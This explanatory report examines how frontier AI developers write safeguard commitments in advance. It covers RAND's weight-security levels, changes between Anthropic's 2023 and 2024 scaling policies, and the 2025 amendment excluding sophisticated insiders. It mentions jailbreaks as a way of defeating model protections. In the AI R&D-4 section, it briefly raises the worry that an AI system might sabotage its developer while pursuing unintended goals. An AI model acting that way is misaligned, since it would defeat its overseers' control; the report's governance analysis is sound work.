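# Specifying AI safeguards in advance and changing them as capability thresholds approach

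## What does an if-then commitment say about safeguards?

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, then stated protections will be in place. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing such promises in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was first, with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

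An if-then commitment has two halves. The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. The "then" half sets out the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches the threshold, or once the developer can no longer rule out that it has. Developers write both halves for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own policy, described the aim as dealing with risks "not present at the time the policy is written" that could emerge rapidly. Drafters therefore have to decide which safeguards will be good enough against a danger nobody has yet met, and some of the necessary tools may not have matured. If they specify too little, the developer ends up choosing its own safeguards when it most wants to release the model.

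### One commitment, worked through

A common example concerns biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that a person with the right expertise could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a relatively modest budget. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

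Karnofsky turns this worry into a threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the rough figures given in the paper's notes, "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent, and the actor might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant experience.

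Under the commitment, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor "would reliably fail to elicit such advice from it". It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store such a model until it can, which probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

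These two conditions guard against different people, so policies treat them separately. A deployment standard is a set of requirements meant to stop users from misusing a model they can access. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found ways of prompting a model, known as jailbreaks, that get it to comply anyway. A security standard is meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it until it stops refusing. Meeting one standard therefore doesn't remove the need for the other.

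Theft also makes economic sense because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND, an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (RAND, 2024). It estimates that the computing needed to run such a model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

### What the early texts asked developers to write down

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared in the same month as Anthropic's policy and explained the general idea behind it. METR, then called ARC Evals, wanted each policy to cover capability limits, protections, evaluations, the response if a model passed the limits, and accountability. For protections, METR asked developers to identify which aspects of their current measures were necessary to contain catastrophic risks.

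METR's best guess for the bioweapons case was that a developer must meet two requirements. Users, including the developer's own staff, must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and security must be strong enough for the developer "to be confident that no malicious actors could steal the weights". If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even inside the company. It must secure the weights as well as it can if it cannot prevent theft, and build no further models with such capabilities until its security is sufficient.

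METR meant these as illustrations, but they are strict. "No malicious actors" covers a foreign intelligence service as well as a lone criminal. Karnofsky's version from a year later names only terrorists, so a developer could meet it more easily. Karnofsky also said more about how a developer might show that its safeguards work. For deployment, the Carnegie Endowment paper proposes red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to extract the dangerous behaviour and certifies the safeguards only if it fails. Security is harder to specify because it depends on many practices at once, and a weakness in one can undo the rest. The paper suggests RAND's security guidelines as a starting point.

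Both texts present early commitments partly as a planning tool. A developer that expects to reach the tripwire in a given number of years can work backwards to decide how many people it needs on jailbreak defences and on security. This only works if the requirement is definite enough to build towards. Yet neither text treats the first draft as final. Karnofsky describes the whole field as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that many current mitigations could look ill-conceived after another year or two. METR expected developers to revise their policies but wanted assurance that changes would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

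Governments took up the idea in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

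The signatories agreed to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented". A company could satisfy this by explaining how it would choose its safeguards when the time came, without naming any of them. The firmest clause was that companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories also affirmed a set of current best practices, which included investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. That promise applied immediately, whatever a model's capabilities. The companies could change their approaches later, provided they published the changes and their reasons.

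Of the twelve later policies that METR compared in December 2025, all include deployment safeguards, and all but one, from the South Korean company Naver, include security for model weights. These counts show how widely developers accepted the two categories, but they include any policy that addresses the subject, however loosely.

### Three ways of writing a requirement

A developer that wants to be more definite must choose a form for its requirement. A control list specifies measures to install, while an outcome standard specifies a result to achieve, such as resisting a given class of attacker. A third option is to require a safety case. Before going ahead, the developer must then produce a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting.

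Suppose a developer has a model like the one in Karnofsky's example and wants to stop its own employees from stealing the weights. The table gives an illustrative wording in each form. The measures in the control list come from RAND.

| Form | How the requirement might read | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | The developer will keep the weights on dedicated devices, give staff access only through an interface that restricts copying, require more than one person to authorise sensitive access, and run an insider threat programme. | Whether each measure is in place |
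| Outcome standard | An employee, including a senior researcher, will be highly unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. | Whether realistic attempts at theft fail |
| Safety case | Before storing the model, the developer will produce a written argument, with test results, that an employee is highly unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. The argument will cover each known route to the weights and the evidence that would refute it. An independent reviewer must accept it. | Whether the reasoning holds and the evidence supports it |

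The three versions share an aim, but a developer can meet one without meeting another. It might install every control on the list and still have the weights stolen by a route nobody had listed. It might also achieve the outcome with quite different measures. An outcome standard depends heavily on how it defines the attacker, so changing a few words in that definition can remove a whole group of people from its scope.

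### The RAND security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report Karnofsky refers to, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It defines each level by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on the report's guidelines in their policies.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
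| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
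| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

To decide what each level requires, the research team interviewed more than 30 experts and compiled 38 methods of attack, from password cracking to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, the team scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. A measure against a method generally belongs to the lowest level at which the attacker scores above 1. The team then adjusted the lists to account for interactions between measures and the need for several layers of defence.

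Every level therefore combines an outcome standard with a control list. The definition names the attacker, and a "benchmark" lists the minimum measures the experts thought a system would need. RAND cautions that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so completing the list does not prove that a developer has reached a level. A developer's policy or a regulator has to specify which level a particular model needs, because the scale does not.

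Confidence is lower for the higher security levels. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

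RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3. SL2 assumes an attacker with no existing access to the organisation, and RAND notes that this leaves out insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. It defines an SL3 system as one that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Its examples of insiders include disgruntled employees and "a senior member of the organization's research team", so SL3 covers senior staff and people who already have access to the systems that hold the weights.

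The SL3 benchmark calls for fewer people with authorised access, software interfaces that make copying harder, an insider threat programme, and red-team exercises that include insider attacks. These measures can hinder research, because researchers need to work with the models. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure without a sharp cut in the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would reduce the conflict between security and research, since many uses of a model do not require read access to all of its weights. SL4 adds occasional integrity testing of employees, and SL5 requires supervised physical access for everyone.

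RAND put insiders and criminal groups in the same class because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes those needed for both. A developer with strong defences against outside hackers would therefore still fall short of SL3 if it lacked many of the measures needed against its own staff.

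## How precisely was Anthropic's ASL-3 standard written before it was needed?

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard twice before any model needed it. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered tier of safeguards in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and ASL-3 is the first tier above ASL-2, the 2023 baseline. RSP 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, 20 months before the company activated ASL-3. RSP 2.0 replaced it on 15 October 2024, seven months before activation. Later versions have since replaced both, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July of that year.

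It helps to compare the two on precision and strictness separately. A promise to keep logs for one day is precise but weak. A reviewer would struggle to test a promise that nobody will ever steal the weights, even though it is strict. Anthropic changed both precision and strictness in 2024, and not always in the same direction.

### The 2023 text

Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's tiers for handling dangerous biological materials. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to have "containment" measures, mostly security, in place before it trained such a model, and deployment measures before anyone used it, including its own staff. It expected these requirements to be difficult and thought they might start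 to constrain it within a year or two, which turned out to be about right.

The main deployment requirement was a red-teaming test. World-class experts, working with prompt engineers, would attack the system with all its protections running. The system would pass only if they could not extract information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse, in cybersecurity as well as in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic expected the test to take "at least many dozens of hours" for each topic. This was a forecast, since Anthropic said at the start of the same sentence that it would refine the method. The figure was also imprecise, because one reviewer might read "many dozens" as 50 hours and another as 150.

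The rule on patching had a similar weakness. Under the policy, Anthropic would promptly fix any jailbreak it learned of that enabled catastrophic harm, for example within 50 per cent of the time in which such harm could realistically occur. If an attacker with a new jailbreak would need at least ten days to get enough help to do serious damage, the company would have five days to fix it. But the deadline depends on an estimate of how long the attacker would need, and the policy contains no such estimate. A summary table in the same document lists "maximum jailbreak response times" among the ASL-3 measures, but the text doesn't specify a maximum.

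The standard's firmest numerical requirement was for log retention. Anthropic would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, or have its customers keep them, and would do the same for all internal use, including training. Anyone with access to the records could check this directly.

On security, Anthropic listed measures after setting a goal that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". In a footnote, it defined non-state attackers as hackers, terrorist groups and industrial spies, apart from about ten groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic put no figure on "significant expense", which could mean very different amounts, since the budgets that RAND later gave its two classes of state attacker differ a hundredfold.

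The measures appear in an appendix as "security themes". Some are definite enough to tick off:

- employees' devices run only approved software;
- staff reach the weights through managed interfaces and cannot download them;
- each set of credentials has a limit on how many queries it can make;
- the insider threat programme requires multi-party controls, so that no one person can take a sensitive step alone;
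- a dedicated security red team supports testing for insider threats.

Other themes, such as segmentation "to a high threshold" and "funding for substantial capacity", are so general that a company could hardly fail to meet them. Anthropic called the whole appendix a preview and promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures once RAND had published its report.

Anthropic explained near the start of the policy why it left so much open. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas any level above ASL-2 covered models that nobody had built. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it" and said that it would have to act on some provisions before it could reasonably specify others. It therefore decided to define ASL-3 immediately and leave ASL-4 until a model reached ASL-3. ASL-3 was supposed to be the level that the company could already describe,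 but it was still preparing the ASL-3 measures as it wrote them down.

### The two versions compared

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic combined an outcome standard with part of a control list. In RSP 2.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it kept an outcome standard, dropped most of the list, and added something close to a safety case. For each standard, the company must now satisfy a set of criteria, several of which require it to "make a compelling case" or demonstrate a result.

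| Subject | RSP 1.0 (September 2023) | RSP 2.0 (October 2024) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming effort | Expected to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, by world-class experts | No set hours, level of access or pass mark | Less exact |
| Red-teaming result | Experts fail to extract information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to do harm | Probably looser |
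| Uses that need red-teaming | All, including internal use | Generally accessible systems; access controls and monitoring for staff and trusted users | Looser |
| Patching | Promptly, for example within 50% of the time in which catastrophe could occur | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability | Less exact on time, wider in scope |
| Logs | At least 30 days | Any necessary retention | Looser |
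| Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents with other AI developers | Required | Absent | Looser |
| Theft by non-state groups | Unlikely to succeed | "Highly protected" against a named list of groups | Clearer about whom, vaguer about how well |
| Theft by states | Impossible without significant expense | Untargeted campaigns in scope; programmes that target the company out of scope | Clearer and looser |
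| Theft by insiders | Multi-party controls and insider-threat testing | Employees in scope; "robust" controls against "most insider risk" | Stricter aim, fewer named measures |
| Security staff | Funding for substantial capacity | Roughly 5–10% of employees, as an expectation | More exact |
| Proof that the standard is met | Quarterly progress reports to the board | A Safeguards Report for each standard, with approval renewed at least yearly | Stricter |

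The new deployment standard requires Anthropic to meet seven criteria to show that its protections are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic must map how someone could misuse the system and build several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses. It must pass red-teaming and show that it will find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It must state in advance what monitoring evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. It must also set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and document how a model will meet all of these criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

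The security standard has four criteria: threat modelling, alignment with established security frameworks, audits, and the same documentation for partners' systems. For the second, Anthropic lists the categories of protection it expects, such as encryption, access management and deception of intruders, but it can choose almost any measure within them.

### Looser, stricter or only vaguer

Anthropic loosened the standard most clearly for state attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, whether through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider. In 2023 it had promised to make such theft expensive. It justified the exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. The new boundary is much clearer than the 2023 wording, "significant expense", but it protects against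 less. The standard also excludes about ten well-resourced non-state groups, as it already did in 2023.

Anthropic also removed some minimums. It replaced a requirement to keep logs for 30 days with one to keep "any necessary" logs, which lets the company decide that a week is enough. The 2024 policy omits the 2023 promise to share red-teaming results and news of security threats with other developers. For internal use, it replaces red-teaming with access controls and monitoring. It also drops cybersecurity as a trigger for ASL-3 and makes it a subject for continuing assessment.

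The new test for red-teaming is harder to classify. "Greatly increases" sounds like a higher bar for harm than "significantly enables", so more leakage might be acceptable. The comparison has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for measuring risk, to avoid a race to the bottom. The 2024 criterion compares the system with "other available tools" and doesn't specify whether those include rivals' chatbots. But the word "consistently" may add little, because the 2023 test already considered how often the experts succeeded.

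In 2024, Anthropic dropped its example time limit for patching but had to show that it would identify compromises as well as fix them. In 2023, the clock started when somebody informed the company of a vulnerability. For the attacker who needs ten days, a fix on the ninth day would have missed the 2023 example limit but might satisfy the 2024 wording. A jailbreak that nobody reported and the company never noticed would have broken no patching rule in 2023, but would count as a failure under the 2024 rule.

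The treatment of insiders is also mixed. The 2023 goal listed hackers, terrorists and industrial spies but not employees, although the appendix contained measures against insiders. In 2024 Anthropic added "internal employees" to the list of people the standard must stop, but removed multi-party controls and insider-threat testing from the binding text. In a footnote, it promised robust controls against most insider risk without naming any, and excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened that exclusion in May 2025.

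Anthropic still planned both measures, but it could now abandon either without breaking its policy. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described the compromise of insiders' devices as the company's highest-risk route to theft and multi-party authorisation as one of its main areas of work. On the day of the rewrite, Anthropic also included both measures in a published list of planned safeguards, which it labelled "non-binding".

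Several changes did tighten the text. Anthropic must argue in a written Safeguards Report that its safeguards are good enough, and publish a summary when it deploys the model. It must also tell a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. The audit criterion includes independent tests by expert attackers, though Anthropic only has to "develop plans" for audits and "expects" them to take this form. The new range for security staff is 5 to 10 per cent of employees. This might discourage later cuts, but it didn't require Anthropic to hire anyone, because about 8 per cent of employees already worked on security by May 2024, according to the company.

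Anthropic also specified what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance". These could include blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was adequate, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would not train an equally capable model until it met the security standard.

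The policy as a whole shows a similar pattern. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 73 commitments from the 2023 text into the 2024 one. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 47 of them, strengthened 10, and added 22 new ones. The figure of 47 may overstate how one-sided the rewrite was, because Zhu counts a commitment as weakened even if it was also strengthened in some respects, as the ones on patching and insiders arguably were. Zhu was also the only human coder and relied heavily on Anthropic's own Claude models to classify the changes.

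Zhu also checked whether readers could have learned of the changes from Anthropic's own account. That account fully identified 35 of the 79 material changes, pointed to the general area of 32 and missed 12. In the changelog's one entry for the ASL-3 safeguards as a group, Anthropic described them as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", but did not mention that it had removed a 30-day minimum and the promise to share incidents. In another entry, it said that it had "clarified" which attackers are in scope, which is true, but not that its promise about states had become weaker. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening when a developer publishes no changelog or reasons. Anthropic published both, but readers still had to compare the two policies to find all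 the material changes.

### Why Anthropic wanted less prescriptive requirements

According to the changelog, Anthropic made the change so that it could adapt its safeguards more flexibly as its understanding of risks and protections improved. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that the company kept its core commitment not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that keep risks acceptable.

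In its May post, Anthropic wrote that in a fast-moving field it is often hard to define safeguards in advance, or even the criteria for judging them, so very specific requirements are unlikely to last. It proposed to outline the expected measures and set "attestation" standards that they must meet before use. For security, it would state the goal of stopping non-state attackers without fixing the detailed controls. To prove later that it had met this goal, it would use a process that included detailed control lists, review by disinterested experts and board approval.

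In a footnote on red-teaming, Anthropic explains that a sensible pass mark depends on how good its monitoring is and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. For example, a system that blocks nearly every attack, but whose operators take weeks to notice the few that succeed, might be as safe as one that lets more through but whose operators close each gap within hours. Yet only the first would meet a fixed limit on successful attacks. A drafter in 2023 could not have known which kind of system the company would build.

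The lessons of the first year are weaker evidence. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance, it found a small number of shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy described. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. But all of these shortfalls were in capability testing. No model had yet needed ASL-3, so Anthropic's case for loosening the ASL-3 safeguard requirements rested on a prediction that they would become unsuitable over time, not on experience of applying them.

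Anthropic also carried out only part of its May proposal, which was to replace detailed controls with attestation. The 2024 policy removed the controls, but the attestation it requires is weaker than the kind Anthropic had described. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" that the safeguards are sufficient. They then share the decision with the board, which does not have to approve it, and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Outside experts give feedback that will generally inform later improvements, and for high-stakes issues the two officers will "likely" ask for it before they decide.

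### Who can check an outcome?

An outcome standard is harder for outsiders to check than a list of measures. An auditor can check whether logs go back 30 days, but to find that a company failed to keep "any necessary" logs, the auditor must first show which logs were necessary. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic will follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, so the company interprets its own vague terms. The 2024 policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not the "substantive outcomes" that an outcome standard sets.

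One critic on the forum LessWrong went further, commenting under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a copy of the October announcement. The critic complained that practically nothing was now predefined, including the safeguards, and that the final decision lay with a chief executive who had strong commercial reasons to deploy. The critic also asked why the company needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its evaluations either, and the critic withdrew that part of the complaint. The complaint is also too strong about the safeguards, given the named attackers and the eleven criteria. The question about timing is stronger, because if Anthropic knew more about its safeguards in October 2024 than in September 2023, it could have replaced the old numbers with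 better ones.

Anthropic itself had argued for setting standards in advance. In May 2024, it wrote that clear commitments to particular capability test results help prevent production pressures from relaxing its standards, even if the thresholds end up somewhat crude. The same pressure applies to safeguards, perhaps more strongly, because by the time a company judges them, it has a finished model waiting for release.

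Still, the numbers in the 2023 text would have caught only some failures. Hours of red-teaming measure effort, and a team can spend many dozens of hours on the wrong attacks. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people who find a requirement unreasonable may meet its letter and ignore its spirit. He thinks the deployment standard partly succeeded even though it had no fixed protocol, and that it pushed the company to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks for particular dangerous uses than they would otherwise have been. This is the opinion of someone who helped to run the policy, but it suggests that staff can work towards an outcome if they agree on what it is.

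Karnofsky recalls that people at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 required for security. Some thought it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights could not steal them. Others thought it didn't require protection against sophisticated insiders at all. He considers the first goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the second even without some of the main controls it built for ASL-3. The 2024 text could support either reading, since it covered employees but committed Anthropic to dealing with "most" of the risk they posed.

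## What did Anthropic change about insider threats eight days before activation?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered the insiders with the best opportunity to steal the company's model weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic called the new version, RSP 2.2, "a minor revision". On 23 May, the day after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused the company of quietly relaxing a requirement at the last minute to meet it. "Quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic had published its reasons and a marked-up copy of the change, and Greenblatt gave it credit for both.

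### The old footnote and the new one

In the RSP 2.0 footnote, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic kept this wording in RSP 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, so the footnote remained in force until 14 May.

The old exclusion covered only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic expanded the exclusion to insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. It also replaced its promise about "most" insider risk with one about "basic" insider risk.

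The new footnote defines both kinds of insider by their access. A basic insider has neither standing nor time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or "can request time-limited access". Neither definition depends on skill, so a skilled hacker in the finance department without such access is a basic insider, and a researcher with standing access is a sophisticated one even with ordinary computer skills.

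| Insider | RSP 2.0 and 2.1 | RSP 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No access, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| No access, compromised by a state | In scope unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| Can request access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| Standing access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| Standing access, highly skilled and compromised by a state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

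Under the older versions, anyone in scope counted towards the insider risk. Anthropic had promised to deal with most of that risk, but had not guaranteed protection against any particular person.

The amendment's larger change concerned insiders who act for themselves, such as a disgruntled engineer or a researcher who wants to sell the weights. RAND had these insiders in mind when it defined its SL3 security level. The change for state-compromised insiders was smaller than it looks, because the main text already excluded state programmes that work through insiders and the amendment brought the footnote into line with it.

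### How many people can request access?

The size of the excluded group depends mostly on the words "can request". At many companies, an engineer can ask for access to a restricted system and somebody else decides whether to grant it. Read literally, the definition covers everyone who is allowed to ask, including people who never have and people who would be refused.

Anthropic's own plans made this group more important. Under its non-binding plan of October 2024, Anthropic would replace standing, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, which staff would receive after giving a justification and getting another employee's approval. Most people who work with the weights under such a system obtain access by request, so Anthropic could carry out its plan fully and still exclude nearly all of them from the standard.

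The two definitions also overlap. Someone who may request access but doesn't currently have any is both a basic insider, against whom Anthropic promised robust controls, and a sophisticated insider, whom it placed out of scope. Anthropic didn't explain which systems "process" model weights. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers any employee who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

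In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, 40 have standing access to the systems that process its weights, 360 can request temporary access, and 600 have neither option. If everyone who can request access counts as a sophisticated insider, the new footnote excludes 400 people. If the 360 count as basic insiders until they receive access, it excludes only the 40, plus anyone who currently has temporary access. Anthropic has published no such figures for its own staff, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

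### Jailbreaks, sabotage and the case for excluding insiders

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that neither of the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security called for protection against the insiders it was excluding. It gave a separate reason for each threshold.

The CBRN-3 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that this danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its protections. A universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats those protections, is more likely to cause this than theft of the model. A jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of would-be attackers in a day, but a thief may keep a stolen copy private. Anthropic added that only a "relatively small number of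 employees" might be capable of stealing the model.

Greenblatt objected that stolen models can spread too. Even if thieves want a model only for its commercial value, their copy could still reach many other people. Its danger could also grow after the theft, as people find better ways to draw out models' abilities. A developer can patch a jailbreak on its own servers, but it cannot recall copied weights. This makes a successful theft worse than a typical jailbreak, even if it is much less likely.

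On this threshold, though, Anthropic has the stronger argument, at least for Opus 4. It needs only the modest assumption that a novice is more likely to find a working jailbreak than a stolen copy of the model. Greenblatt himself had some sympathy with the argument and thought a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not very dangerous. Anthropic's claim about numbers is weaker. On the broad reading, the exclusion would cover 400 people in the invented firm, and "relatively small" would be an odd description of that group. Perhaps only a few of them could steal the weights, but Anthropic offered no evidence on that.

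Anthropic justified excluding insiders by arguing that there were too few potential thieves to change the overall risk. It could not reuse its argument for excluding the most capable states, which was that the model would add little to their ability to do harm, because it could not say the same of an ordinary employee or of whoever bought the weights from one.

The other threshold, AI R&D-4, covers models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company wrote that the danger at this threshold generally does not depend on theft. It was more worried that the AI system itself might commit sabotage inside the company while pursuing goals its developers never intended. Better protection against theft by employees would do little to prevent that.

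Greenblatt thought this reason much weaker. A model that can replace a junior researcher would be valuable to any rival developer, because it works fast and costs little. He guessed it might speed up AI research by about half. A careless or hostile developer who got hold of it could build more dangerous models sooner.

Anthropic's own policy supports him here. RSP 2.2 still required the ASL-3 security standard at AI R&D-4, which would be strange if theft barely mattered there. The earlier text is even harder to reconcile with that view. In October 2024, Anthropic had a single threshold for research automation, which a model would reach either by replacing an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. The company required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need protection against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". It split the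 threshold in two in March 2025 and reserved the stronger protection for the higher part. By May it was arguing that theft was largely irrelevant to the lower part. Anthropic may have had good reasons for changing its mind within seven months, but it didn't explain them in the two sentences in the changelog.

### The standard had to last until the next threshold

Greenblatt's most important objection is that even if ASL-3 security was good enough for Opus 4, it also had to be good enough for much more capable later models. A security standard has to protect every model between the threshold that triggers it and the one that triggers the next standard.

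RSP 2.2 shows how wide that range was. For weapons, ASL-3 would apply until a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. For AI research, it would apply until a model could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would reach the higher AI research threshold if it caused two years of such growth to happen in one year. That would be a 35 × 35 increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

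A model just short of that mark would be extremely valuable to a thief, but the threats covered by the policy would still exclude every employee with access to the model. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until AI was speeding up AI research about fivefold. He suggested that the lower research threshold should trigger ASL-4 instead.

Anthropic could answer that it was free to tighten the standard as its models improved, but a general intention to do more later is not an if-then commitment. In RSP 2.2, it committed to improving its insider protections as it prepared for "higher security levels", without specifying a date or capability. It had also said it would reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

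### How much protection did the amendment remove?

The old promise was weaker than some of the criticism suggests, because it covered only "most insider risk" and so allowed that some employees might succeed. A defender of the amendment could say that the company had only specified which part of the risk it had always meant to exclude.

The invented firm shows why this defence is weak on the broad reading. Suppose the average person among the 400 who have or can request access is *r* times as likely to steal the weights as the average person among the other 600. The first group accounts for 400*r* units of risk and the second for 600. Guarding against only the 600 would cover most of the risk if *r* were below 1.5, but access surely gives a thief a bigger advantage than that. If *r* were 10, the 600 would account for only 13 per cent of the risk, and the firm could not honestly claim to have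 dealt with "most" insider risk without guarding against some of the 400.

On the narrow reading, the 40 people with standing access would account for most of the risk only if each posed more than 24 times the risk of the average person among the other 960. This is possible but not obvious. So whether the amendment clarified the old promise or drastically cut it depends on who can request access and how much they could do with it.

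Outside criminals remained in scope, which limits the harm from the change. Suppose a criminal gang steals the login of one of the firm's 360 engineers and files an access request in her name. The firm must still stop the gang from stealing the weights, so it has to restrict what her account can do, look for unusual transfers and check requests before granting them. Many of these controls would also hinder the engineer if she tried to steal the weights herself.

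Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that criminals typically break in by taking over an insider's account, so he doubted that a company could be "highly protected" against them if it was not robust against its own technical staff. The two arguments are compatible. If Anthropic did protect the weights against organised criminals, it must have kept much of its protection against insiders, but if it took the new exclusion as permission to relax controls on staff accounts, it probably weakened its defences against criminals too.

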